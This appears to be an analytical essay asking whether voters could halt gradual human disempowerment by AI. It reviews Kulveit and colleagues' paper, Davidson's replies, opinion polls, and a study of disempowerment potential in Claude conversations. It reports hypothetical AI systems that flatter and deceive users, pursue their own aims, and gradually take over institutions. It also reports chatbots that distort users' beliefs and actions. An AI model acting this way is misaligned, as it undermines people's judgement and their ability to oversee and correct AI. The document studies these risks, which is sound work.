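# Would a democratic backlash stop gradual disempowerment before it became entrenched?

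## The question and the ideas needed to judge it

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, without a seizure of power. Each handover is an act of delegation, in which an AI system is given work or decisions that a person used to handle. For example, a bank might let software approve its loans, or a ministry might let a model draft its regulations. These choices can add up to a loss of influence that nobody intended. According to *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, humanity could lose control of its future this way even if developers keep AI systems from scheming or seeking power, though people disagree about how serious the problem is.

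Whether gradual disempowerment could happen in a democracy depends a good deal on how voters would respond. Sceptics expect people to notice that they are losing influence and to vote or organise against it. Defenders of the idea answer that people mostly choose to delegate, and do so gradually, which leaves them little to rally against and weakens their means of resisting. The two camps can easily talk past each other if they differ on whether "stop" means a delay of a few years or a permanent end, or on whether "disempowerment" applies to most citizens or to every human being.

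### The argument of the 2025 paper

The dispute centres on *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. They first circulated it in January 2025, and ICML, a major machine-learning conference, published a version later that year.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because of explicit influence, which people exercise on purpose, as when they vote or boycott a company. The rest of the reason is implicit influence, which comes from institutions needing people's work, taxes and cooperation. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated even in years without an election. A firm that treats its staff badly loses them to a rival. Most people who benefit from these pressures never think about them.

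The next step in the argument is that AI removes the need for people. Once machines do the work better or more cheaply, the firm can do without its staff, and the government can raise revenue from sources other than taxes on wages, much as some oil states do now. Competition pushes both firms and governments to replace people, because managers and ministers who keep them in the process lose ground to those who do not.

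Implicit influence then falls directly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that explicit influence weakens too, even though people would still have the vote. Politicians may come to rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws and to carry out much of the implementation, leaving the people's sovereignty largely nominal. AI may also worsen faults that institutions already have. For example, a media company that chases attention at its audience's expense will do more damage with better tools for attracting it.

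The last step concerns how losses spread. Economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people buy and vote. This is why *Position*, in its conference summary, answers "Not necessarily" to the question "Wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, for example, but the companies that profit from replacing them would have the motive and the growing means to influence both the state and public opinion.

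"Gradual Disempowerment" also says in the same summary that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests *only* because they needed human participation. The argument depends heavily on the word "only". If courts, constitutions, habits and sympathy have also helped keep institutions aligned, then removing the need for people would weaken that alignment without necessarily ending it, and voters would have more means of responding than the argument allows. The answer "not necessarily" means only that a successful response isn't guaranteed, which leaves open how likely one is.

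### How much influence, and whose

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have less and less influence over their society. An example would be a country that pays every adult a comfortable income from the profits of automated industry. Its citizens are healthy and its parliament still sits, but the members approve budgets that AI systems write and that no member could rewrite, and elections change little except who the members are. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot secure even basic needs. They no longer earn wages, no public payment has replaced them, and families cannot afford housing or electricity because automated businesses outbid them for land and power.

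The two kinds would probably provoke very different reactions. People facing hunger and eviction would have strong reasons to revolt, though perhaps few means left to do it. People in the comfortable country would have little to complain about, even though their situation may still be a catastrophe by some definitions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count permanent disempowerment as a possible endpoint even where people remain numerous and prosperous, but they add that this is partly a value judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

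We also need to specify who loses control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that control is always relative to somebody, so one group may be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales likewise distinguishes between a few people using AI to disempower everyone else and the world growing so complex that humans in general struggle to understand and shape it.

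Some sceptics accept that most people could lose influence but deny that everyone would. Tom Davidson's rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, are among the more detailed replies to the paper. He finds it believable that the owners of capital and the controllers of AI could keep their influence while most people lose theirs. He doubts that these owners and controllers would lose it too unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their users do not share. That may well be right, but it does not show that a democratic backlash would work. If a few hundred people could still change course and the other billions could not, voters would have lost control even though some humans had kept it.

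### What would count as a backlash, and what as too late

Democratic backlash means voting, protest, litigation, strikes or campaigning by large numbers of people to limit or reverse delegation to AI. A poll in which most respondents dislike AI is not a backlash until people act on that dislike. A company's decision to hold back a product for its own reasons is not a backlash either. Residents who fight a data centre over their electricity bills are a harder case, and count only to the extent that they also want to restrict what AI systems do. The 2023 screenwriters' strike in the United States clearly qualifies, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites it as an example of workers who contested the use of AI and demanded protective rules.

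Such action can succeed to different degrees. It may only delay delegation for some years. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, are the usual example of organised resistance to technology, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. A backlash may instead win a partial limit, where people keep certain decisions, such as criminal sentencing, while delegation continues elsewhere. Or it may achieve a lasting halt to the loss of influence.

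A lasting halt in this sense need not stop AI, or even delegation, because people who hand over a great deal of work keep their influence if they can take the work back when they wish. But only a lasting halt would refute Kulveit and colleagues outright. A delay helps only if people use the time. A partial limit is vulnerable because, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, losses of influence in one area can spread to others. For example, a country might reserve its courtrooms for human judges but still let automated companies finance the parties whose ministers appoint the judges.

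Entrenchment is the point after which ordinary political means can no longer reverse the loss of influence. Sienicki and Sienicki require both that people have lost meaningful influence and that they have no realistic means of restoring it, so heavy dependence on AI is not enough. Democracies already delegate to unelected bodies such as central banks and constitutional courts. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this works because legislatures and voters can monitor these bodies, assess their performance and revoke the arrangement. The same paper warns that the relationship could reverse if the agent came to understand the public far better than the public understood the agent.

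This suggests a test for a particular decision, such as who receives a disability benefit. Suppose a clear majority wants people to make that decision again and elects a government that promises to bring this about. To do so within its term, the government would need the legal authority, the records, enough staff who still know how to judge a claim, and officials willing to carry out the order. The delegation is entrenched if the government could not do it in that time and had no realistic way to rebuild what was missing. A delegation that looks complete may therefore not be entrenched. Entrenchment on the scale that matters here would mean that the delegation of most of the decisions by which a society steers itself was entrenched in this sense.

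In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) offer a way to track how close that point is. They look at decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants. A coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. In a committee of five that votes by majority, each of the ten possible trios is a minimal coalition. If AI systems hold three of the seats, one trio contains no humans and none consists only of humans, so the two people can decide nothing without an AI vote.

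Counting seats will miss agenda control, which Moon and Boudreaux treat as a separate route to the same loss. All five members may be human while an AI system selects the options that reach them. The end state of their model is a single minimal coalition that decides every question, but people could lose the practical ability to turn back long before that, for example when the last officials who know how to do the work retire. Their report's advice that organisations should check whether they could restore human decision-making is therefore probably more useful than the formal end state. Short of a real attempt at reversal, a rehearsal is the closest people can come to observing whether they could still turn back.

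### Models that fix the answer in advance

Much of the theoretical work in this area uses models, and a modeller's assumptions about institutions can determine the result. Institutions are exogenous if they stay fixed whatever happens in the model, and endogenous if delegation and public reaction can change them. For example, job losses might lead angry voters to elect a new government that restricts automation.

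In the simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), institutions are exogenous, meaning that the agents cannot change them. The simulation follows 100 agents over 200 steps. At each step, an agent either does a task itself and becomes more capable, or delegates it to AI and loses a little capability. Agents delegate more when the AI is far better than they are and when their neighbours delegate, and occasional outages force all of them to work without it. The agents cannot vote, pass laws or protest. If they become permanently dependent on AI, that result shows what happens when nobody can legislate, but it doesn't test whether people would legislate if they could.

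Fixed rules are sometimes a sensible choice in a model. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) starts with an economy free of government intervention and introduces one policy at a time, to see how each would affect inequality as automation advances. This can show which policies would help, but not whether any government would adopt them. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), a model of automation and welfare, has a similar limit. It holds several quantities constant, but acknowledges that in reality rising inequality feeds political instability, which in turn constrains further automation.

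Jedlička makes the same criticism of the gradual scenarios themselves. He reads Kulveit and colleagues as including only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaving out the mobilisation and conflict that have tended to accompany disruptive technology. This is a little too strong, since by his own account they consider revolt and expect AI-assisted security forces to contain it. But they do not explain when resistance would succeed, and his evidence that people resist does not settle that either.

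Sceptics also assume the point in dispute. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment partly by saying that humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But the two camps disagree about whether that power will still work.

Letting the rules change does not by itself favour either side. In *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, Jacobs and Zamparelli let voters choose how much to automate. Households that live mainly on wages want less automation than households that live on capital, and where wealth is more concentrated than labour, one person, one vote produces less automation than a competitive market would. In *Automation and Repression*, the state acts for the owners of capital, who fear a revolt and can respond by restraining automation, sharing the proceeds or repressing dissent.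 They prefer repression unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or capital is very scarce. Repression allows more automation, which in turn encourages more repression. Much of the difference between the two results comes from who makes the decision at the outset. Jacobs and Zamparelli let voters choose the level of automation but treat their equal vote as fixed.

### The chain of conditions

For a backlash to prevent entrenchment, several things have to go right together. Their joint probability can't be found by estimating each one separately and multiplying, because they affect one another and share causes. A single dramatic failure of an AI system could alert the public, give campaigners a cause and frighten legislators, while mass unemployment might raise anger but also take away the power to strike. People can also try again after a failed attempt, as long as they still have the means.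 If one of these conditions fails, disempowerment might still not follow, because companies or officials might hold back for their own reasons, but voters could not be relied on to prevent it.

1. People notice. They have to see that they are losing influence and connect the loss with delegation, while many of the individual handovers are making their lives easier.

2. They organise. This depends on salience, which is how much weight voters give an issue when they decide how to vote, as distinct from what they think of it. Someone may favour strict limits on AI and still choose a party for its housing policy.

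3. Rules follow, and hold. Legislatures have to pass binding limits and agencies have to enforce them, and the limits have to outlast lobbying, lawsuits and competition from countries without them.

4. The means of response survive. These are what people need in order to push back: votes that count, reliable information, economic leverage, organisation, and officials who carry out new rules. Delegation can wear down each of them while people are still making up their minds.

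5. All of this happens in time. A law that takes ten years to win is no use if entrenchment arrives in eight.

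## The case that voters would stop it, and the first replies

Sceptics think most of these conditions would hold. Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, makes their case in the most detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that the process would be slow enough for people to study it and respond, that their incentive to stop it would grow as it got worse, and that only a few states and companies would have to agree. Other sceptics add that a large majority can pass a law if it cares enough.

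Davidson asks whether humanity as a whole would lose control and says little about elections, so his arguments need some adapting before they apply to voters. Kulveit and at least one co-author of the 2025 paper replied to him in the comments beneath the notes.

### There would be time to respond

Davidson contrasts gradual disempowerment with a coup or an AI takeover. By the time a coup or takeover becomes apparent, it may be too late to act, and powerful people or AI systems would be working to defeat any resistance. Gradual disempowerment would happen over a longer period, so people could learn from its early stages and use capable AI to help them respond. He concludes that most of the work on it can wait.

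This argument has a lot of merit. A legislature that wanted to restrict delegation to AI today would have to guess which uses will matter. Ten years into the process, it could draw on court cases, failed projects and comparisons between countries to write a much better law.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people may take irreversible steps before a backlash comes, such as making very capable AI systems generally available. No parliament can recall a system once thousands of people hold copies. Other countermeasures take a long time to prepare, so a government that waits until the need is obvious will finish too late.

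This reply defeats the advice to wait, but only for irreversible steps, and much delegation can be reversed. A ministry can cancel a software contract, though perhaps at great expense. The more serious difficulty is that Davidson expects people to respond better later because they will know more, while defenders of the idea expect them to have less leverage by then. Both could be right, since the public might understand its situation perfectly in 2040 but have less power to change it than it had in 2030.

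The argument also depends on the pace of change. Rose Hadshar, a colleague of Davidson's, told 80,000 Hours that human institutions would be able to respond in time if change continued at its usual pace, but that she does not find this very plausible. She and Davidson disagree about the danger but agree that slower change would reduce it, and one can at least try to estimate how much time institutions would have to respond.

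### The worse it gets, the more people will want to stop it

Davidson writes that if everyone faced absolute disempowerment, every human would have an extremely large incentive to solve the problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar makes a related point about a different danger, that of a tiny group taking all the important decisions. She writes that almost everyone has an interest in preventing this, including most people who are powerful today, who might lose out to rivals. She allows that ordinary regulation might be enough to keep power distributed, since voters, civil society and the media will try very hard to keep what they have if they can tell what is going on.

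But this incentive is strongest under absolute disempowerment, when people may have few means left to act on it, and much weaker under relative disempowerment. Davidson, who argues the other side, concedes that leaders similarly lack strong selfish reasons to stop the process if they expect to survive and stay rich.

One of Kulveit's co-authors went further in the comments on Davidson's notes, arguing that leaders may knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for the next hundred years and their AI then takes over their domain. Once some leaders accept, the rest come under pressure to do the same, because anyone who refuses may lose their position much sooner. Davidson answered that a leader could hand over to an AI that represented his interests, so the bargain is bad only if the AI is misaligned. The co-author disagreed, saying that even without misalignment, circumstances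 can force people to choose between keeping power now and keeping it later.

The co-author's reply works better for elected politicians than for the dictators and chief executives whom Davidson mostly had in mind. A finance minister with a term of four or five years doesn't need a hundred-year bargain to decide to automate the tax office. The minister can announce the savings before the next election, and if the country later finds that nobody remembers how to run a tax office, a different minister will have to deal with it.

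But voters might not let the minister do it. The tax officials who lose their jobs are voters too, and their loss is immediate. A growing incentive therefore makes resistance more likely but not reliable, and it has the least effect when losses are small, delayed or pleasant.

### Only a few actors would have to agree

Davidson thinks coordination would be fairly easy because only a few states lead in AI and governments can regulate the few large AI companies. He describes the leading states' situation as an iterated prisoner's dilemma. In a single prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If they play repeatedly, each can punish the other's cheating in the next round, which can make cooperation stable. For example, two countries might agree to keep people in command of their armed forces,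 each knowing that if it automated command, the other would too.

This works only if there is a next round. If one country could gain a decisive lead by cheating once, the threat of punishment would do little to deter it. The countries also have to be able to detect cheating, and Davidson himself describes why they might not be able to. To check that a rival's AI will honour a commitment, one country's AI might have to inspect all of the rival's training data and code. The rival would refuse, fearing that the inspecting AI would pass on the rival's secrets.

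Even leaders who trust each other have to decide how to divide the gains from restraint. The co-author who described the hundred-year bargain also pointed out that there is usually no clearly correct way to split the benefits of cooperation. Suppose one country is two years ahead. It wants limits that preserve its lead, while its rival wants limits that allow it to catch up. Both prefer either agreement to none, yet they may spend years arguing about which to sign. This is a good reason to expect delay but a weaker reason to expect permanent failure, since states do sometimes settle such disputes.

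Mowshowitz doubts that the number of actors is small. He asks how people would agree to limit the deployment of AI if they can't agree to pause its development. A few companies build the most capable systems, but every firm, ministry and household can use them, and each gains an advantage by doing so. He thinks limiting use would require far more intrusive rules than limiting development.

He is right that Davidson counted the builders and not the users. Still, a rule that binds a few suppliers can affect millions of customers. A government could forbid AI companies to sell a product that decides asylum claims without a human official, and it would not have to inspect every immigration office. The rule would be much harder to enforce if customers could run a freely available model of similar quality on their own machines.

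An agreement among a few dozen leaders would also not be a democratic backlash, even if it kept humans in control. A small group can more easily agree on restraint, but it can also more easily agree to keep the benefits for itself. Voters would gain from such an agreement only if they still had some power over the people negotiating it.

### A large majority can pass a law

One commenter on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025) argued that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot reliably make a particular company turn off a data centre and stop running a particular AI model. Even a supermajority could not be sure of succeeding, and certainly could not do it quickly. The commenter thought critics of the gradual disempowerment argument could therefore reasonably point out that companies already ignore laws and a few people already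 hold much of the power, and that so far this has had little to do with AI.

Another commenter replied that supermajorities could do such things fairly reliably if they cared a lot. If a supermajority of the United States Congress wants a law, and its members have reason to vote for it because a supermajority of voters agrees, Congress can probably pass it, perhaps even against the president's wishes. The commenter granted that a supermajority of citizens could fail because it leaves out the people with power, but argued that this would show that power is unequal among humans, not that humans as a whole have lost it.

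Whether voters can close one data centre on demand is a poor test of their power. The legal protections that stop a majority from shutting down a company it dislikes also stop it from shutting down a newspaper or a mosque. A slow majority that has to act through general laws may still be powerful. So the failures of today's majorities don't show that voters could never restrict delegation.

They do count against any confidence that voters would succeed. The commenter who doubted majorities answered that people with power and people without it often want different things, partly because of the gap between them. If so, members of Congress may not want what voters want, however many voters there are. The supermajority argument also assumes that the public already cares a lot, which a gradual and mostly convenient process might prevent. The argument is probably correct about what a motivated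 majority could do while its legislature still responds to it, but it leaves open whether that majority would form and whether its law would hold.

### Losses and defences can both spread

Much of Kulveit and colleagues' case depends on losses of influence spreading between the economy, culture and the state. In the comments, Kulveit's co-author complained that Davidson had examined the economy in isolation and missed this.

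Davidson had argued that at least some people would still own capital after wages disappeared, and that AI would invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned high wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to humans. Because humans would have the money, they would decide which culture sold. Their wealth and influence over culture would let them keep their influence over the state.

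He answered the co-author with a good question. If the three systems reinforce one another, and they start out serving people fairly well, why wouldn't they reinforce one another in that direction? Voters could tax automated companies and use some of the money to support independent newspapers, which would then expose attempts to weaken the vote. The spillover reply shows that voters can't safely ignore a defeat in one area, but it does not show that defeats will outnumber victories. That depends on the strength of competitive pressure, which neither side has measured.

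Kulveit worried more specifically about using the state to protect people's place in the economy. Property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people who live on dividends or public payments need it to behave well even more than workers do. Davidson replied that everything already depends on the state. A commenter defending Kulveit's point answered that a worker whose savings are stolen can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses the pension may starve.

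That reply succeeds because, although the same state may enforce the same laws in both cases, its failures do more damage when people have nothing to fall back on. As a partial remedy, Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Nobody would then depend on the government renewing a payment each year. A fund in each citizen's name would probably be harder to cut quietly than a line in a budget, though a later government could still tax it heavily or seize it.

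They also disagree about culture. Davidson treats people's tastes as a constraint on what AI systems can profitably produce. Kulveit objects that culture largely creates those tastes, and points out that anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money already influence some of the richest people alive. If he is right, wealth doesn't guarantee that people will keep wanting what they want now, and a public might come to approve of handing over power. Davidson replies that humans would own the AI systems that produce the culture. But the owner of an entertainment company may care only that people watch what it sells.

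### How an outcome that almost nobody wants could happen

Zershaaneh Qureshi put the sceptical case to Hadshar in an interview for 80,000 Hours in December 2025. Qureshi asked why the vast majority wouldn't win, since almost everyone would lose if a tiny group came to make all the important decisions. Hadshar was discussing power ending up with a few people, but she thinks this overlaps heavily with gradual disempowerment, and she doesn't think it matters much to the analysis whether humans or AI systems end up with the power.

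Hadshar gave two main reasons. Laws, norms and institutions developed over centuries to restrain people working at human speed, and may fail against very large numbers of AI workers acting much faster. People may also fail to understand what is happening, because events are confusing or someone is deliberately misleading them.

She then gave several reasons why even people with a clear interest in resisting might not do so. They may be worrying about a war, their jobs, or whether AI systems deserve rights. They may lack basic information, such as who has the best models and what deals large companies and governments have made with each other, and so could mistake a permanent transfer of power for ordinary lobbying and corruption. Voters who fear for their incomes may also campaign for more generous public payments but forget to ask for political safeguards, which would matter more once they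 lived on those payments.

Finally, people who might resist may accept money not to. If automation produces enormous returns, anyone with some capital could become very wealthy by today's standards. Hadshar fears that many people would accept this even if it meant their children would have no political rights.

These last reasons answer Davidson better than the argument from speed does, because they could apply even in a slow transition and to people who understand their position. They also point to a gap in the sceptical case. Almost nobody wants to lose all influence, but people vote instead on measures such as a tax cut, a faster health service or a larger monthly payment, and a majority may want each of these.

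Hadshar offers these as possibilities and does not say how likely they are. Voters can ask for both money and safeguards, and trade unions have often bargained for both pay and a say in how a workplace is run. She also accepts that people would fight "tooth and nail" if they could easily tell what was happening and had no more pressing concern. She and Qureshi therefore both expect strong resistance to a visible loss of power, but they differ on how visible and how pressing it would be.

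### Davidson argues the other side

Davidson tried to make the strongest case for the view he was criticising. He imagined a world with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting AI for particular customers. In this world, the AI systems did not seek power but were somewhat misaligned, and the people who used them most freely got ahead.

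People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. They decide that AI systems should sometimes pursue their own preferences, or that the world twenty years from now is not their concern. They prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them, so companies supply it. A minority sees what is happening and warns others, who take the warnings as insults. Hundreds of officials and executives would have to cooperate to stop the process, but many of them distrust one another or deny that anything is wrong. The checks and balances within democracies make agreement harder. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that spends more than 99% of the value it creates on its own aims and returns only the rest to its user.

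He found this coherent but doubted that culture would change so much. He argued that large cultural changes often happen because older generations die, and he expected people to live far longer in such a world. A commenter replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they leave work and fall out of touch, and that almost everyone might go through something similar. Davidson also expected power to be more concentrated than in his story, which would make it easier to coordinate.

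He then tried again, assuming the technical problem of alignment was solved. Companies might still decline to offer truthful AI because the truth made them look bad, and might end up deceiving themselves. People who cared about the truth could keep their share of the world's wealth, but that share might be below 1%. If a vote decided how to use humanity's future resources, this minority would be outvoted. In this version, voters have the power to prevent the loss but choose it.

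Davidson called the result more convincing than he had expected, but still not a large threat. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and he thinks this honesty might well carry over to other matters. He also expects employees of AI companies to want truthful systems for themselves. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

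His estimate is only a guess, from notes he describes as very rough, and he gives no absolute figures. If the likelier outcomes had a 20% chance, for example, the scenario he doubts would have a 2% chance. The estimate is also very weak evidence about whether voters would succeed, because he counts extreme power concentration, in which nearly all of them would have lost their influence, among the likelier outcomes.

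### What "aligned" and "control" mean

Part of the dispute is over what "aligned" means. Kulveit wrote in his comment on Davidson's notes that the word commonly describes an AI that does roughly what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with AI of that sort. If the word instead means AI that carries out what humanity would want after full reflection, he agrees that the danger depends on misalignment. In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues also use the word in a third way, calling economies and states aligned when they broadly produce what people prefer.

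Davidson accepted the common definition but said he would still worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. The remaining disagreement was about facts, and much of it concerns how far keeping AI under control would reduce its performance. Kulveit's co-author expects safe systems to perform so much worse that competition will stop companies from using them, even when the companies know how to build them. Davidson expects millions of fast AI researchers to work on alignment for years, which could make any halfway state between aligned and misaligned AI unstable.

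Suppose two companies start at the same size and only one keeps people in charge. If this delays it by a single month, it falls slightly behind but survives. If it instead grows by 5% a year while its rival grows by 10%, it is about a tenth of its rival's size after fifty years. A national law could remove this disadvantage by binding both companies, but it would not bind a competitor abroad. Researchers could test which case is closer to the truth by comparing how AI systems perform with and without human control as both improve.

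It also matters whom an AI is aligned to. Kulveit expects government systems to serve the state as an institution, leaving the people nominally in charge to approve whatever it produces, much as British officials act in the name of a king who decides very little. If the systems served a president personally, the result would be closer to a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens would fight it. Davidson asks why officials who saw the first outcome coming wouldn't change the AI's goals. This is a factual question about organisations, and the answer may differ between a small ministry and a large army.

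The disagreement over "control" is harder to resolve with evidence. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control by getting them more of what they want. He says that leaving important decisions to humans in such a world would be like leaving them to a ten-year-old. Someone who defines control as the ability to change course would call the same arrangement a loss of control, however good the results. The two commenters who argued about supermajorities were divided in a similar way. Both accepted that power is unequal, but one saw most people's lack of control as the problem, while the other was asking about humans as a whole.

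The two views would differ about a country where AI runs the government well, the public is content, and no election could reverse the arrangement. On Davidson's view, the voters may have had nothing to stop, while on the other view they have already failed to stop disempowerment, however satisfied they are.

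## First check: would people notice that they were losing influence?

People might notice AI itself, such as a chatbot that answers the phone at their bank. They might notice that it has harmed them, by taking their job or getting a diagnosis wrong. Or they might notice that they and their fellow citizens have less say than they used to over what companies and governments do. Gradual disempowerment is this loss of say, which is much harder to see than a harm. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone's disability benefit, that person knows about it and can appeal. But if the system decides every claim correctly and no minister can change how it decides, claimants have lost influence without anything happening that they would complain about.

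### What the polls show

Sceptics can point to plenty of evidence that Americans, at least, have noticed AI and dislike some of it. When the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in September 2026, 64% said it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and the two parties barely differed on this.

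The answer about human control is the best poll evidence the sceptics have, because it goes beyond harm. But people were saying what they want the government to prioritise, and they may not think control is slipping. Some may also have pictured an AI escaping from its makers, and others a welfare office that nobody can run without software. A government could address the first concern without addressing the second.

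People also seem to care about who makes the final decision. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 60% were uncomfortable with using AI for healthcare tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that respondents were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. Most did not want it to work without human oversight. This suggests that the public can tell the difference between using AI as a helpful tool and giving it authority. But an insurer could meet the demand for oversight by having one clerk approve several hundred AI decisions a day.

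A survey by Elon University in May 2026 came closer to asking about lost agency. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 39% of chatbot users said they were growing overly dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. Only 15% of adults were confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically, while 55% were not. Yet 65% had used a chatbot in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Many people evidently notice some dependence in themselves, but this has not stopped use from growing.

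Someone could give the worried answer to all of these questions without having any opinion on whether voters have less influence over the government than they did ten years ago. The polls do give the sceptics some support, because they show that people will notice AI spreading. The second check covers whether this kind of worry changes votes.

### Why a loss of influence is easy to miss

One reason people might not notice that they were losing influence is that they choose most handovers of decisions to AI and benefit from them. Suppose a town council lets an AI system draft its planning decisions. The system clears a year's backlog in a week, and residents are delighted. The councillors read fewer files each year, until none of them can tell whether a draft is wrong. No resident has been cheated, and most would vote for the same arrangement again.

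Prosperity can also hide a loss of control. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year, and household spending determines what 60 of them are. After automation it produces 500 units, and households determine 100. They can buy two thirds more than before, so they feel richer and more powerful, but their share of the economy's decisions has fallen from 60% to 20%. The rest goes to whatever automated companies and governments want, such as more data centres. Households would have to look at the whole economy to see the decline, because their own finances would have improved.

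Finally, people may judge each year against the last. If citizens lost 3% of their remaining influence every year, no single year would look alarming, but after twenty years they would have lost 46% of it. Ecologists call this a shifting baseline. In fisheries, for example, each generation of fishers treats the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and so underestimates the long-term decline.

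It is much less clear that voters treat political influence this way. Pew found that young adults are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally, according to McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reports that their concern is rising and that they fear for their jobs in particular. This counts against the simple idea that each generation gets used to AI, since one might then expect the young, who have the shortest memory of life without it, to worry least. But today's young adults still remember the years before chatbots, and their fear of unemployment is a fear of harm, not of losing political influence. A real test would require people who had never known a government run mainly by humans.

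There is also a theoretical reason to think expectations matter. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews formal models of how elected leaders weaken the constraints on them. In one, voters compare what a leader does with what they expected. A leader who seizes new powers makes them fear the worst. If he then uses the powers mildly, they feel relieved, and he can end up more popular than if he had never seized them. A government might do something similar with AI, even by accident. For example, it might announce that software will decide all asylum claims, then agree, after an outcry, to keep human judges for appeals. Campaigners might celebrate, even though humans previously decided the initial claims as well as the appeals.

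A shifting baseline is easiest to correct when someone has kept records. Fishers can consult old catch figures. Voters could similarly consult a record of which public decisions people still make and which they could take back, but few governments publish one.

### Consent and regret in conversations with Claude

The most detailed evidence on how people experience a loss of independent judgement comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors are from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and a third, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

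Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort the resident's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is scrubland, their value judgements by pressing them to rank jobs above wildlife, or their actions by drafting a public comment that does not express what they think.

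The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody truly values, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these distortions. A small AI model first screened out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. For distorted actions, asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe.

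More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a fairly loose standard on a scale with only four levels, since it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The rates are therefore best read as rough magnitudes. Anthropic gives them in its own account of the study:

| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
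| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare but can still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Rates were also higher when users were in distress, had become attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority.

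The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and to have taken actions inconsistent with their values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics cannot explain all of this, since the rates also rose within those topics. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as Claude makes fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them, and troubling conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.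 The trend is therefore weak evidence that dependence on AI is growing.

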